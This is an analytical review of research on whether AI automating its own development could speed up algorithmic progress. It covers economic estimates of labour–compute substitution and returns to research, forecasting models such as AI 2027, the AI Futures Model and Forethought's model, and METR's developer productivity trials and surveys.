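A laboratory's gain from extra AI labour depends on how easily that labour can replace experiment compute and on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Researchers have tried to estimate both from data on the past decade or so, but labour and compute grew together over that period. If both grow tenfold, the CES formula gives ten times the research effort at any elasticity of substitution, because the elasticity matters only when one input grows faster than the other. Two laboratories with identical histories could therefore respond very differently to a sudden jump in labour.

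### Estimating substitution from wages and chip prices

Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, try to get around this problem by looking at prices. They assume that each company chooses the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research it wants to do. When compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, the company uses more compute per employee, and the size of the shift reveals the elasticity σ:

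ln(K/L) = constant + σ ln(w/p)

Here K is experiment compute, L is the number of staff, w is the average wage and p is the price of compute. If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, a company uses about 3 times as much compute per employee with an elasticity of 0.5, 10 times as much with an elasticity of 1, and 100 times as much with an elasticity of 2. Earlier work such as *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumed an elasticity of 1.

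The data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. Whitfill and Wu report 27 company-years, although the periods they list add up to only 25. Wages come from financial statements where these exist, and otherwise from job postings, salary websites and news reports. Compute prices are the rental rates of the chips each company was probably using.

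Whitfill and Wu's main estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 2.58, which would mean that labour replaces compute easily and that progress has no compute ceiling. They also try a second version, because researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest models. This version replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, which is experiment compute divided by training compute, and the estimate falls to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

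The table gives both estimates and three of the paper's checks. The rough 95% intervals here use the standard errors the paper reports from its Monte Carlo simulations.

| Data used | Elasticity with compute as the input | Elasticity with frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| All companies and years | 2.58 (1.3 to 3.9) | −0.10 (−0.9 to 0.7) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.2 to 2.7) | −0.77 (−1.9 to 0.3) |
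| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.7 to 3.9) | −0.01 (−0.8 to 0.8) |
| All, with compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.7 to 1.1) | −0.13 (−0.4 to 0.2) |

The same history can support opposite conclusions about whether compute can substitute for staff. Suppose a company's staff stays the same size while compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages. The company buys 300 times as much experiment compute, and its training runs also grow 300-fold. Measured in raw compute, it responds to a lower price by buying far more, so compute looks like a good substitute for staff. But if we count frontier experiments instead, the company runs as many as before, even though each one now costs 30 times as much relative to wages. It does not replace any of them with staff, so the two seem impossible to substitute.

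Neither estimate is convincing. Companies don't publish their experiment compute, so Whitfill and Wu assume that it is always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This makes the number of frontier experiments the same for every company in every year, so a regression can't show how companies change it. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the second estimate "badly wrong".

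The first estimate has a different problem. A company that expected larger models to earn more would have bought more compute even at unchanged prices, and the regression would count this as substitution. Whitfill and Wu point out that if raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the regression should not change the estimate, but doing so changes the estimate completely. The estimate also falls to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently. With equal weights, an elasticity of 0.89 would again put a ceiling on progress, at about 325 times today's pace.

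The data also come from years when compute per employee rose enormously, whereas automation would lower compute per worker because many more AI workers would share the same chips. Even a perfect estimate of how companies use extra chips might therefore not apply to a laboratory with a thousand times more labour.

### How fast ideas get harder to find

Even if labour could fully replace compute, progress would slow if each improvement took much more work than the last. Forecasters describe this with the returns to research, r, the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when research input doubles. If r is 1.25, quadrupling the input (two doublings) produces 2.5 doublings of efficiency, making it 5.7 times as high. If r is 0.8, the same increase makes efficiency only about 3 times as high. The input can be the yearly amount or the cumulative total, since both double equally often when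 research grows at a steady rate.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, estimate r with an equation from growth economics:

growth rate of A = θA^(−β)I^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency, I is research input and θ is a constant. A larger β means ideas get harder to find more quickly, and a larger λ means adding researchers who work in parallel helps more. If efficiency grows at a constant rate, input must be growing just fast enough to offset the rising difficulty, so λ times the growth rate of input equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. The returns to research, λ/β, therefore equal the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of input.

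Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling efficiency lets a laboratory run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Research input is then proportional to efficiency, A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress therefore keeps speeding up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

The acceleration can be gradual. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, sets r at 1.25 based on the software estimates from Erdil and colleagues, with a λ of 0.4 and a β of 0.32. With these values, each doubling of efficiency would raise the growth rate by only about 6%. The model also allows for roughly tenfold uncertainty in β.

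#### Estimates for chess and for AI

Some of the best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose developers updated it frequently between 2013 and 2024. Erdil and colleagues can measure how much less computing each version needs to play equally well, including a jump in 2020 when the developers added neural networks. They estimate r for Stockfish at 0.825, below the threshold.

Research input is harder to measure than efficiency, even in chess. One could count the people working on the leading engines, or everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs. Suppose efficiency doubled six times while the first group doubled in size eight times and the second four times. The first count gives an r of 0.75 and the second gives 1.5. Erdil and colleagues add that counting researchers leaves out growth in the compute used for experiments. In many cases, no measure of input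 explains the data significantly better than assuming that input has no effect.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, apply the method to AI, using the number of published papers as the input. Their central estimates of r are above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and highest for language models. But the uncertainty is very large, and the range of estimates includes values below 1. Counting only papers on language also misses ideas from other fields. For example, residual connections, which are part of every Transformer (the design behind today's language models), came largely from computer vision.

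Their second method uses OpenAI's spending and staff from 2022 to 2025. Compute spending grew about 3.7 times a year and staff about 2.3 times, while algorithmic efficiency tripled each year. They give compute a weight of about two-thirds, which is roughly its share of research spending. In natural logarithms, the calculation is

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

Cunningham and colleagues get almost the same result in a simpler way. They assume that staff, experiment compute and efficiency all triple each year, which gives an r of 1. Most of the uncertainty is in efficiency growth. The estimates they collect range from 1.5 to 10 times a year, which would give an r between 0.4 and 2.1 if inputs still tripled. Their input figure may also be out of date, because it leaves out the compute that runs AI researchers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute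 used by internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

All these values describe a period when compute was growing. If compute stays fixed, only the growth in labour counts. Ho and Whitfill show that if the elasticity of substitution is 1, r must be multiplied by labour's weight of about a third. This reduces the estimate of 0.96 to about 0.32 and puts all their other central estimates below 1. If the elasticity is below 1, the reduction grows as labour becomes more abundant. An r above 1 in past data is therefore not enough to show that AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips could keep accelerating progress.

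Cunningham and colleagues also cite work by Erdil and colleagues and a 2025 analysis by Eth and Davidson as evidence that past algorithmic progress would not have kept accelerating if research input had stayed constant. Any self-sustaining acceleration would have to come from AI adding to that input.

### Gains that appear only at scale

The returns estimates treat growth in algorithmic efficiency as a product of research, but part of the measured growth may come from larger training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this by training small language models with and without the main innovations of 2012 to 2023. Together, the innovations they tested made training only 7.9 times as efficient at small scale, whereas an earlier statistical estimate put the total gain over those years at 22,000-fold. Multiplying the innovations'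 separate effects would have given 21.7, so estimates that combine effects measured separately can be far too high.

Much of the missing gain seems to come from one innovation, the Transformer, which becomes more valuable with scale. Before it appeared in 2017, many language models used a design called the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at several sizes, up to 29 million parameters for Transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to match a weak Transformer and 29 times as much to match a better one.

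Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the compute of a large model from 2023. At that scale, switching from the LSTM to an early Transformer makes training 352 times as efficient. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data multiplies efficiency by another 3.7, a gain that also depends on scale. All the other changes they include multiply it by only 2.6. The total gain is a factor of 3,360, and the first two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

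This extrapolation covers a huge range, because the fitted trends start at about a millionth of the 2023 training compute. The whole field has also tuned transformers for years, so better settings for large LSTMs could narrow the gap. Gundlach and colleagues found that the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain if the difference between the trends is 25% larger or smaller. But they did not run experiments on training data, and their study excludes everything after 2023, including reasoning models.

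If the result holds, a company can appear to make algorithmic progress without inventing anything. Suppose it trains the same improved Transformer every year with more compute. Its algorithmic efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, because the Transformer's advantage increases with scale. The gain over an ordinary Transformer is always a factor of two, so the growth rate with that baseline is zero. Using the 63% figure to estimate returns to research would attribute gains to researchers that came from buying chips.

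#### What this means for a laboratory with fixed compute

Davidson gives a related reason to expect lower returns when hardware stops growing. Each increase in scale may have made new discoveries easy to find, since nobody had looked for algorithms that work at that scale. A million AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have to keep looking for algorithms at the same scale.

However, scale-dependent ideas can still be valuable when compute is fixed. If a company with 2023's chips were still using LSTMs, finding the Transformer would help it enormously without any new chips. A large laboratory could make another such discovery at its present scale, but recognising it would be difficult because a small experiment would show only a fraction of the benefit. Gundlach and colleagues note that some methods might even make small models worse and large ones better. A laboratory that used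 extra labour to run more small experiments could miss such methods altogether.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that the causation could run the other way. Researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected compute to keep growing. In a long chip shortage, they might have looked for ways to get more from small runs, as academic labs do to some extent today. The historical data can't rule this out, because the leading companies never had to work for years with a fixed amount of compute.

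### Experiments that could settle the question

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already learned most of what they can from statistical studies of the existing data. The growth equation comes from economies in which research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, but automation could multiply research labour by orders of magnitude within a few years. They propose three kinds of experiment instead.

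One possible study would measure how much algorithmic progress comes from better training data. If data accounts for most of it, a rapid acceleration from software alone may be less likely, although AI could also help produce and filter data. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison of web datasets that partly answers this question. Most of the older datasets were within a factor of three of each other in training efficiency, though one new dataset's creators claimed a tenfold gain.

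Another experiment would test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues ran such an experiment comparing LSTMs and Transformers, but their largest models were tiny by current standards. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that testing at the frontier takes as much compute as training a frontier model, and few organisations have that much.

The most direct proposal is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and see how much they discover. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed a trial that randomises both labour and compute among the evidence they would like companies to produce. They suggest making it cheaper by using AI labour instead of people. It would be even cheaper to survey research managers on how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

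Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark is close to a small version of the trial with AI labour. Claude Opus 5's compute multiplier more than doubled when it reasoned at full effort, so more thinking replaced some experiment compute on those problems. But this was one agent thinking for longer, so the result is little evidence of what would happen if thousands of agents were added that share the same chips.

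The elasticity is also easier to estimate from large changes in labour. With equal weights and fixed compute, doubling labour speeds up progress by 33% if the elasticity is 0.5 and by 41% if it is 1. Managers could hardly tell these apart in a survey, and a trial would need very precise measurements to do so. A company cannot hire 100 times as many researchers for a trial, but it could run 100 times as many AI agents on a small problem while keeping their experiment compute fixed.

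## Models of AI speeding up its own development

Until a company runs such experiments, forecasters have to put their best guesses into a model and calculate the results. Models from the AI Futures Project, Forethought, and Cunningham and colleagues all contain the same loop, in which better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI does better research, and better research improves the algorithms. The models differ in how strong they assume this loop is and how much of it depends on research taste.

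### AI 2027's multipliers

For the AI 2027 scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland gave each of a series of milestones a progress multiplier. The multiplier was 5 for a superhuman coder, 25 for an AI that matches the best human researcher, 250 for one far beyond that level, and 2,000 for a superintelligence, which is much better than the best people at nearly all mental work. They also estimated how long each step would take human researchers without AI help, then ran a simulation in which the multiplier rose gradually between milestones. For example, if the step from 25 to 250 would take people ten years, and the multiplier grows by the same percentage with each year's worth of human progress, the step takes about eight weeks.

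The AI Futures Project has since found several faults in the timeline forecast that accompanied the scenario. The forecast implicitly assumed that if AI permanently doubled the speed of software research, algorithmic efficiency would permanently grow twice as fast, even though ideas get harder to find. Experiment compute did not limit progress in the model, and a bug overstated the research speedup from AI systems that could not yet do all the coding.

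With Lifland's median settings, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, while its replacement predicts December 2031. About two years of this five-year difference come from a smaller effect of early automation. Experiment compute, slower growth in chips and staff, and revised parameters each account for about one year. The developers say that better modelling changed their views more than new evidence about AI did, so the next version will probably move the dates again.

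### From coding to experiments to progress

The replacement, the AI Futures Model of December 2025, starts by dividing coding into many tasks, with AI taking over more of them as effective compute grows. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so a few that AI can't do limit overall coding progress. By default, the model accounts for diminishing returns by raising total coding labour to the power 0.5 and experiment compute to the power 0.65. It then combines the two in a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula, with an elasticity of about 0.87, to get the rate at which the laboratory completes experiments.

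Taste determines how much the laboratory gets out of them:

research effort = taste × rate of experiments

Leaving out a constant, research effort then raises algorithmic efficiency, A, according to

growth rate of A = research effort × A^(−β)

where β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The resulting effective compute determines how well the next AI systems code and choose experiments.

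With an elasticity below 1 and a fixed stock of chips, the speed-up from better coding has a limit, but nobody knows how large it is. The developers' 90% range for the speed-up from unlimited coding labour is 2 to 201. Any further acceleration on the same chips must come from better research taste.

### The taste-only singularity

The AI Futures Project uses the term "taste-only singularity" for a scenario in which better taste alone makes AI's research uplift double faster and faster. In this scenario, AI has already taken over all research, compute is fixed, and coding no longer improves, so research effort grows only as taste improves.

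Suppose taste doubles m times whenever effective compute doubles. With training compute fixed, effective compute grows only through efficiency A, so taste is proportional to A^m and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(m−β). Progress speeds up if m is greater than β, so that each gain in efficiency improves taste more than it makes the next gain harder. Each doubling of uplift then takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the previous one.

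The table shows how much this ratio matters if the first doubling takes six months.

| Length of each doubling compared with the last | Where the ratio comes from | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 times | AI 2027's takeoff forecast, median settings | 1.6 years |
| 1 times | Threshold for a taste-only singularity | 5 years |
| 1.2 times | AI Futures Model, median settings | 13 years |

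Lifland's median settings don't produce a taste-only singularity, because each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. By the formula above, taste would have to improve about a quarter faster to reach the threshold. But the uncertainty is large, and successive doublings got faster in 38% of his simulations. In 17%, they sped up at least as much as in AI 2027. These calculations leave out the ceiling on taste, which slows progress somewhat.

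Progress can still be quick without a taste-only singularity, because the full model also includes growth in compute and improvements in coding. In Lifland's simulations, the time from full automation of coding to superintelligence was under a year in 26% of cases and under three years in 43%. His own estimates are higher, at 30% and 60%. The model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips, and the chance that laboratories with plenty of AI labour will switch to research that needs less compute. Kokotajlo trusts the model less for this period than for predicting when coding will be automated. He thinks disagreements about how to model this period matter more than evidence about any one parameter.

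The least certain input is probably m, the speed at which taste improves. The developers had no record of AI's research taste in 2025, so they looked at how quickly AI systems had moved through the human range on other measures and assumed that taste would improve similarly. They also used the estimated 3.7-fold gap between top and median researchers to convert each step through the human range into a gain in research value. The 12 people who supplied that estimate therefore have a large influence on whether the model produces a singularity.

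### Forethought's model

Davidson and Houlden describe Forethought's model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025). The model starts when AI can do all AI research and estimates how far progress would go without more chips. Its three main inputs are how much faster software research becomes at the start, the returns to research (r), and how much more efficient software can become before it reaches its limits.

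A made-up example shows how these inputs work together. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, it doubles every 7.6 months. Suppose automation makes this five times as fast, so the first doubling takes a month and a half. Ten doublings then take about ten months if each is 10% shorter than the one before, or about two years if each is 10% longer. At the original pace they would take more than six years, so a large initial speed-up can compress several years of progress even if the feedback loop is too weak to sustain the acceleration. Both cases assume that software can still become about 1,000 times as efficient.

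Davidson and Houlden guess that once AI can do all AI research, there is about a 60% chance that the process would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. These are years of total progress at recent rates, including the part that normally comes from more compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR pilot study from August 2025 that did not assume automation. Its median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and its median superforecaster gave 8%.

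The limits are the most speculative input. Davidson interviewed people about how far software might surpass the human brain's efficiency, then had others review the guesses. In a discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, he accepted that the uncertainty is much wider than his simulations allow, and that a wider range would make very dramatic outcomes more likely.

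Forethought's model also treats a smarter AI researcher as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones. The AI Futures Project considers this a much less natural unit than taste. One exceptional researcher may do work that no number of average researchers could match. Davidson argues that two unrealistic assumptions in the model roughly cancel out. One is that greater ability is equivalent to more researchers. The other is that extra copies never stop helping, which is wrong for actual copies but may be reasonable when most of the "copies" stand for greater ability.

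The conversion depends on how much greater ability speeds up research. Davidson's median inputs imply that ten times as much effective compute makes research about 4 times as fast. When he estimated the same speedup partly from Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey of eight researchers, he got 2.2 times. He considered this a fairly big discrepancy and a sign that he may have given too much weight to gains in ability.

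### A condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is strong enough today for AI progress to keep accelerating with no growth in people or compute, but they don't predict dates. They derive their answer from the growth equation that Erdil and colleagues used, in which the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(−β)I^λ, where I is research effort.

Let c be the percentage rise in AI capabilities when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%, and e the percentage rise in research effort when capabilities rise by 1%. With everything else fixed, research effort is proportional to A^(ec). The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λec − β), which increases with A if λec is greater than β. Dividing by β gives the condition:

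(λ/β) × e × c > 1

Cunningham and colleagues set the first factor, the returns to research, at 1. They set c at 6.5, measuring capabilities as the exponential of the ECI. On this scale, a one-point rise in the ECI is one unit of growth in capabilities, so e is roughly the proportional gain in research effort from each extra point. The condition is therefore that e exceeds 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to raise Anthropic's research effort by about 15% to meet the condition.

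A 10% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.6 points to the ECI. If each point adds 9% to research effort, effort rises by about 5.5%, which eventually raises efficiency by another 5.5%. The next round of this loop adds about 3%, and later gains shrink toward zero. At the threshold, each round would add as much as the one before.

Cunningham and colleagues derive the 9% figure from reported uplift, and it puts the loop at a little under 60% of the strength it needs to sustain itself. If the elasticities stayed constant, growth in people and compute would eventually raise algorithmic efficiency about 2.3 times as fast as it would without the loop. But progress would slow if those inputs stopped growing.

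#### How weak the evidence for 9% is

The calculation compares two dates. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that Claude made them 4 times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet on the ECI, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9% per point, compounded.

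Cunningham and colleagues say the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate and the calculation is rough. The staff were also reporting on a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the uplift and the 16 points come from slightly different comparisons. The table shows what other gains over the same 16 points would imply. The two lower figures are the smallest and largest median gains in value in METR's survey of technical workers.

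| Total gain in research effort | e, the response per ECI point | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.02 | 14% |
| 2 times | 0.04 | 28% |
| 4 times | 0.09 | 56% |
| 11.7 times | 0.15 | 100% |

The calculation also treats a gain in staff productivity as an equal gain in research effort, but research also needs compute for experiments. If labour has half the weight, making everyone four times as productive only doubles research effort. That weighting would halve the loop's strength to 28%, even if the survey answers were accurate.

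A more serious problem for the opposite conclusion is that an average over 16 points hides any recent change. If uplift grew from 1 to 2 over the first ten points and from 2 to 4 over the last six, the response would have risen from 0.07 to 0.12, which is 75% of the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the response is probably increasing, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

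The returns to research matter as much as uplift. Existing estimates of efficiency growth imply returns between 0.4 and 2.1. With a response of 0.09, returns of 2.1 instead of 1 would put the loop about 18% above the threshold, while returns of 0.4 would put it at only about a fifth of the threshold. The finding that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining therefore depends on numbers that nobody outside the companies can measure well.

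Another way to estimate e uses what companies spend on running AI researchers. Here e is γ times that spending's share of all research spending, where γ measures how much a more capable model is worth compared with running more copies. Estimates of γ range from 0.15 to 0.3, but they combine two older studies of different tasks and models. Even if γ is 0.3, running AI researchers would have to take up just over half of all research spending for e to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the actual share.

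#### What happens after the threshold

Passing the threshold once does not guarantee an intelligence explosion. AI may be good at improving only some algorithms, and progress can stall when the others become the bottleneck. If AI improves only a process that uses half the training compute, training can become at most twice as efficient, as in Amdahl's law. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

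Acceleration in capabilities could also be limited to areas with quick, clear feedback. An AI might become very good at optimising code and solving mathematics problems, which would be enough to keep speeding up AI development, but barely improve at work that is harder to check. The agents that made progress on the NanoGPT speedrun but failed to write publishable papers show a similar split.

Better algorithms may also need larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training compute multiplied by whichever is smaller, training compute or algorithmic efficiency. If the supply of chips is fixed, better algorithms stop helping once efficiency exceeds training compute.

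Two further feedback loops could make up some of the shortfall. Better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips, although a company that relies on this no longer has a fixed stock of compute. Researchers can also reduce the compute needed to run AI, so that the same chips can run more automated researchers. METR's speedrun results suggest that this second loop is weak at present, because the agents' returns fell quickly as spending rose.

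### Putting TasteVal's trend into the models

Cunningham and colleagues leave research taste to future work, and the AI Futures Project originally had to infer from other skills how fast taste would improve. Jaffe and Sherburn add to both models the recent trend from TasteVal, in which the compute multiplier doubles with every 4.6-point gain on the ECI.

They run 10,000 simulations of the AI Futures Model with the parameters Kokotajlo had chosen by August 2026, except that taste doubles every 4.6 points instead of about every 8.

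| Result | Kokotajlo's parameters | With TasteVal's trend |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | 2030.5 (mid-2030) | 2028.9 (late 2028) |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

The earlier figure of 38% came from Lifland's parameters, so the starting figure of 51% is not an update of it. Jaffe and Sherburn call their results naive extrapolations rather than forecasts. They assume that the recent trend continues throughout the projected period and that parts of taste outside TasteVal, such as problem selection, improve just as fast.

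We can compare the estimates by how much taste improves with each tenfold increase in effective compute. Such an increase adds about 15 points to the ECI, so taste that doubles every 4.6 points improves 9.6-fold.

| Estimate | What improves | Improvement from ten times the effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| TasteVal before GPT-5.2 | Experimental taste | 1.9 times |
| Davidson, partly from the survey of eight | Pace of research | 2.2 times |
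| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Research taste | 3.7 times |
| Cunningham and colleagues, from reported uplift | Research effort | 3.7 times |
| Davidson, median inputs | Pace of research | 4 times |
| TasteVal since GPT-5.2 | Experimental taste | 9.6 times |

These quantities are not identical, but the recent TasteVal trend differs clearly from the others. If the returns to research are 1, research effort has to improve tenfold for the loop to sustain itself, so the trend would almost be enough even without faster coding.

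The AI Futures Model requires less than a tenfold improvement in taste because it discounts labour and compute but not taste. If staff and chips both triple in a year, its exponents of 0.5 and 0.65 reduce the effective increase to a factor of between 1.7 and 2. If efficiency also triples that year, the returns to research effort are between 1.5 and 2, and a 3.2- to 4.5-fold improvement in taste would reach the threshold. Kokotajlo's value of 3.7 falls within that range, which helps explain why his simulations are split almost evenly.

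#### The effect on Cunningham and colleagues' condition

In the other model, Jaffe and Sherburn treat better taste as a second way for AI to raise research effort. More capable AI makes each unit of AI labour more useful, as before, and also gets more out of each unit of experiment compute. A doubling every 4.6 points is a gain of ln 2/4.6, or 0.151, per point. The condition becomes

γ × (share of spending on running AI) + 0.151 × (share on experiments that AI directs) > 0.154

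In a fully automated laboratory, these shares add up to 1. Because 0.151 is so close to the threshold, a γ above about 0.21 is enough for almost any division of spending. More than half of the range from 0.15 to 0.3 lies above that value.

The result changes if people still do some of the research. Suppose a laboratory spends a third of its budget on people, half on experiments and a sixth on running AI, and AI directs all the experiments. Even with γ at 0.3, the left side is only 0.126, about 81% of the threshold. According to Jaffe and Sherburn, a laboratory that spends a third of its budget on people can't meet the condition at all if it spends more than about 30% on experiments.

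The calculation may also count some of the gain from taste twice. A more capable AI researcher is worth more than extra copies partly because it chooses better experiments, so γ may already include taste, although Jaffe and Sherburn assume it doesn't.

### Whether results from one chip carry over

Both calculations assume that, for each extra ECI point, taste in frontier research improves by the same percentage as the compute multiplier on TasteVal. This could hold even if models were much worse at frontier research than at these tasks. If their multiplier in frontier research were always a tenth as high, it would still double with the same gain in ECI.

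The best support comes from four tasks that Jaffe and Sherburn also ran with the scoring method hidden. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 5, the compute multiplier rose 8-fold on the ordinary tasks and 9.5-fold on the versions with hidden scoring. Making the tasks harder to judge lowered the multiplier but didn't clearly slow its growth. However, this compares only two models on four tasks, all still on one chip, and the uncertainty is large enough to hide a big difference in growth.

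Other TasteVal results suggest that there is no single rate to transfer, because efficiency gains differ widely between tasks and the doubling time depends on the compute budget. The rate could easily differ again for a training run on thousands of chips.

Research taste may be harder to learn for large training runs than for small experiments. A model can learn from the results of many one-chip experiments, but a company completes few runs near the size of its largest model. A model could therefore become twice as good at picking small experiments while improving much less at predicting which findings will hold in a large run.

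Frontier laboratories also run many experiments at once. The multiplier for parallel work could grow faster, as Jaffe and Sherburn expect, if better models are especially good at choosing experiments that complement one another. But the models in RTASTE often proposed the same experiments as each other.

Kokotajlo's forecast would still move earlier if the assumption held only approximately. His parameters had taste doubling every 8 points, compared with every 4.6 on TasteVal, so taste in frontier research would need to improve at more than about 58% of the TasteVal rate (4.6 ÷ 8). At half the TasteVal rate, taste would double every 9.2 points and the forecast would move later. The trend is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 3.1 to 8.8 points per doubling. This interval includes Kokotajlo's 8 points, so the data do not firmly rule out his figure even if the results transfer perfectly.

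The benchmark and the forecast are not fully independent either, because Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Brendan Halstead supported TasteVal's design. Their involvement helped produce a measurement in the units their model needs, but it isn't evidence that the model's structure is right. A more direct test of the assumption would be to repeat some of the tasks with 8 and then 64 chips, using the same AI models, and check whether the multiplier still doubles every 4.6 points.

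## Surveys and usage records from AI companies

To estimate whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration, researchers need a figure for how much AI adds to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues took theirs from a survey of Anthropic's staff, but people can be badly wrong about how much AI helps them. Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). On average, the developers believed AI had saved them about a fifth of their time, an error METR puts at about 40 percentage points.

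### Why METR could not repeat the trial

The tools of early 2025 are now out of date, and METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect, and METR considers the data unreliable. In *METR's developer productivity research*, Bowley (2026) says that some posts misread the results as proof of an 18% productivity boost.

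The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had made this worse by cutting the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

Missing tasks like these can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take 10 hours by hand. AI saves 5% of the time on 70 of them and 90% on the other 30. If she keeps those 30 out of the trial, the measured saving is 5%, although AI cuts her total from 1,000 hours to 695, or about 30%. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound. However, she might not have done some of the missing tasks at all without AI, and the time saved on those exaggerates what AI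 is worth to her.

It had also become difficult for developers to say how long a task had taken, because they often did something else while an agent was running. Some developers abandoned tasks when METR ruled out AI, and one completed none of those tasks.

An outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tries to correct for the missing tasks and developers. The correction raises the estimated overall speed-up from about 6% to 20%, using assumptions deliberately chosen to favour AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) goes further and describes the new data as a sign of "material acceleration". The intervals alone don't support that claim, so it depends heavily on what developers told METR in interviews.

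METR is considering shorter trials with better pay, and trials in which everyone gets the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to use AI on all of their tasks or on none. Developers would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join.

### What technical workers say AI adds

Surveys avoid these problems because nobody has to give up AI. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers, 87 software engineers, and 129 academics and PhD students. It asked three questions about how much more valuable AI had made their work. Respondents estimated how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of their work's value they would have produced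 without AI.

The first two questions correspond to serial and parallel uplift, so it should take more than two copies to replace someone who works twice as fast. METR therefore expected larger answers to the question about copies but did not clearly find them. Respondents may believe that a few extra colleagues would hardly get in each other's way, or they may have given the same number twice. The answers about months and the fraction of value differed noticeably, though they should have matched because needing two months means producing half the value in one.

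The survey used the same wording for all three dates. The median respondent estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and expected it to do so by 2.5 in March 2027. METR notes that the 2025 figure is consistent with what developers in its first trial believed around then. But that trial measured a slowdown, so the survey respondents may also have overestimated how much AI helped them.

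The increase could still be informative if people's exaggeration has stayed constant. Developers whose tasks take 19% longer work at 0.84 times their normal speed. If they report 1.3, their answers are about 1.55 times the true figure, and an answer of 2 would correspond to a true figure of about 1.3. This is close to the second trial's result for returning developers, whose 18% time saving means they worked 1.22 times as fast. The agreement may be a coincidence, because the trials measured speed among open-source developers and the survey measured value among a much broader group.

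METR has other reasons to doubt the answers. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and those who did may have unusual views on AI. Its own staff, who know about the first trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more of the value questions. It could check public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. For future surveys inside AI companies, it recommends asking managers or productivity researchers, who may judge the value of other people's work more accurately.

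### Agents at work inside OpenAI

Company records don't depend on anyone's memory. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, from November, estimates how often agents complete such tasks on their own. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

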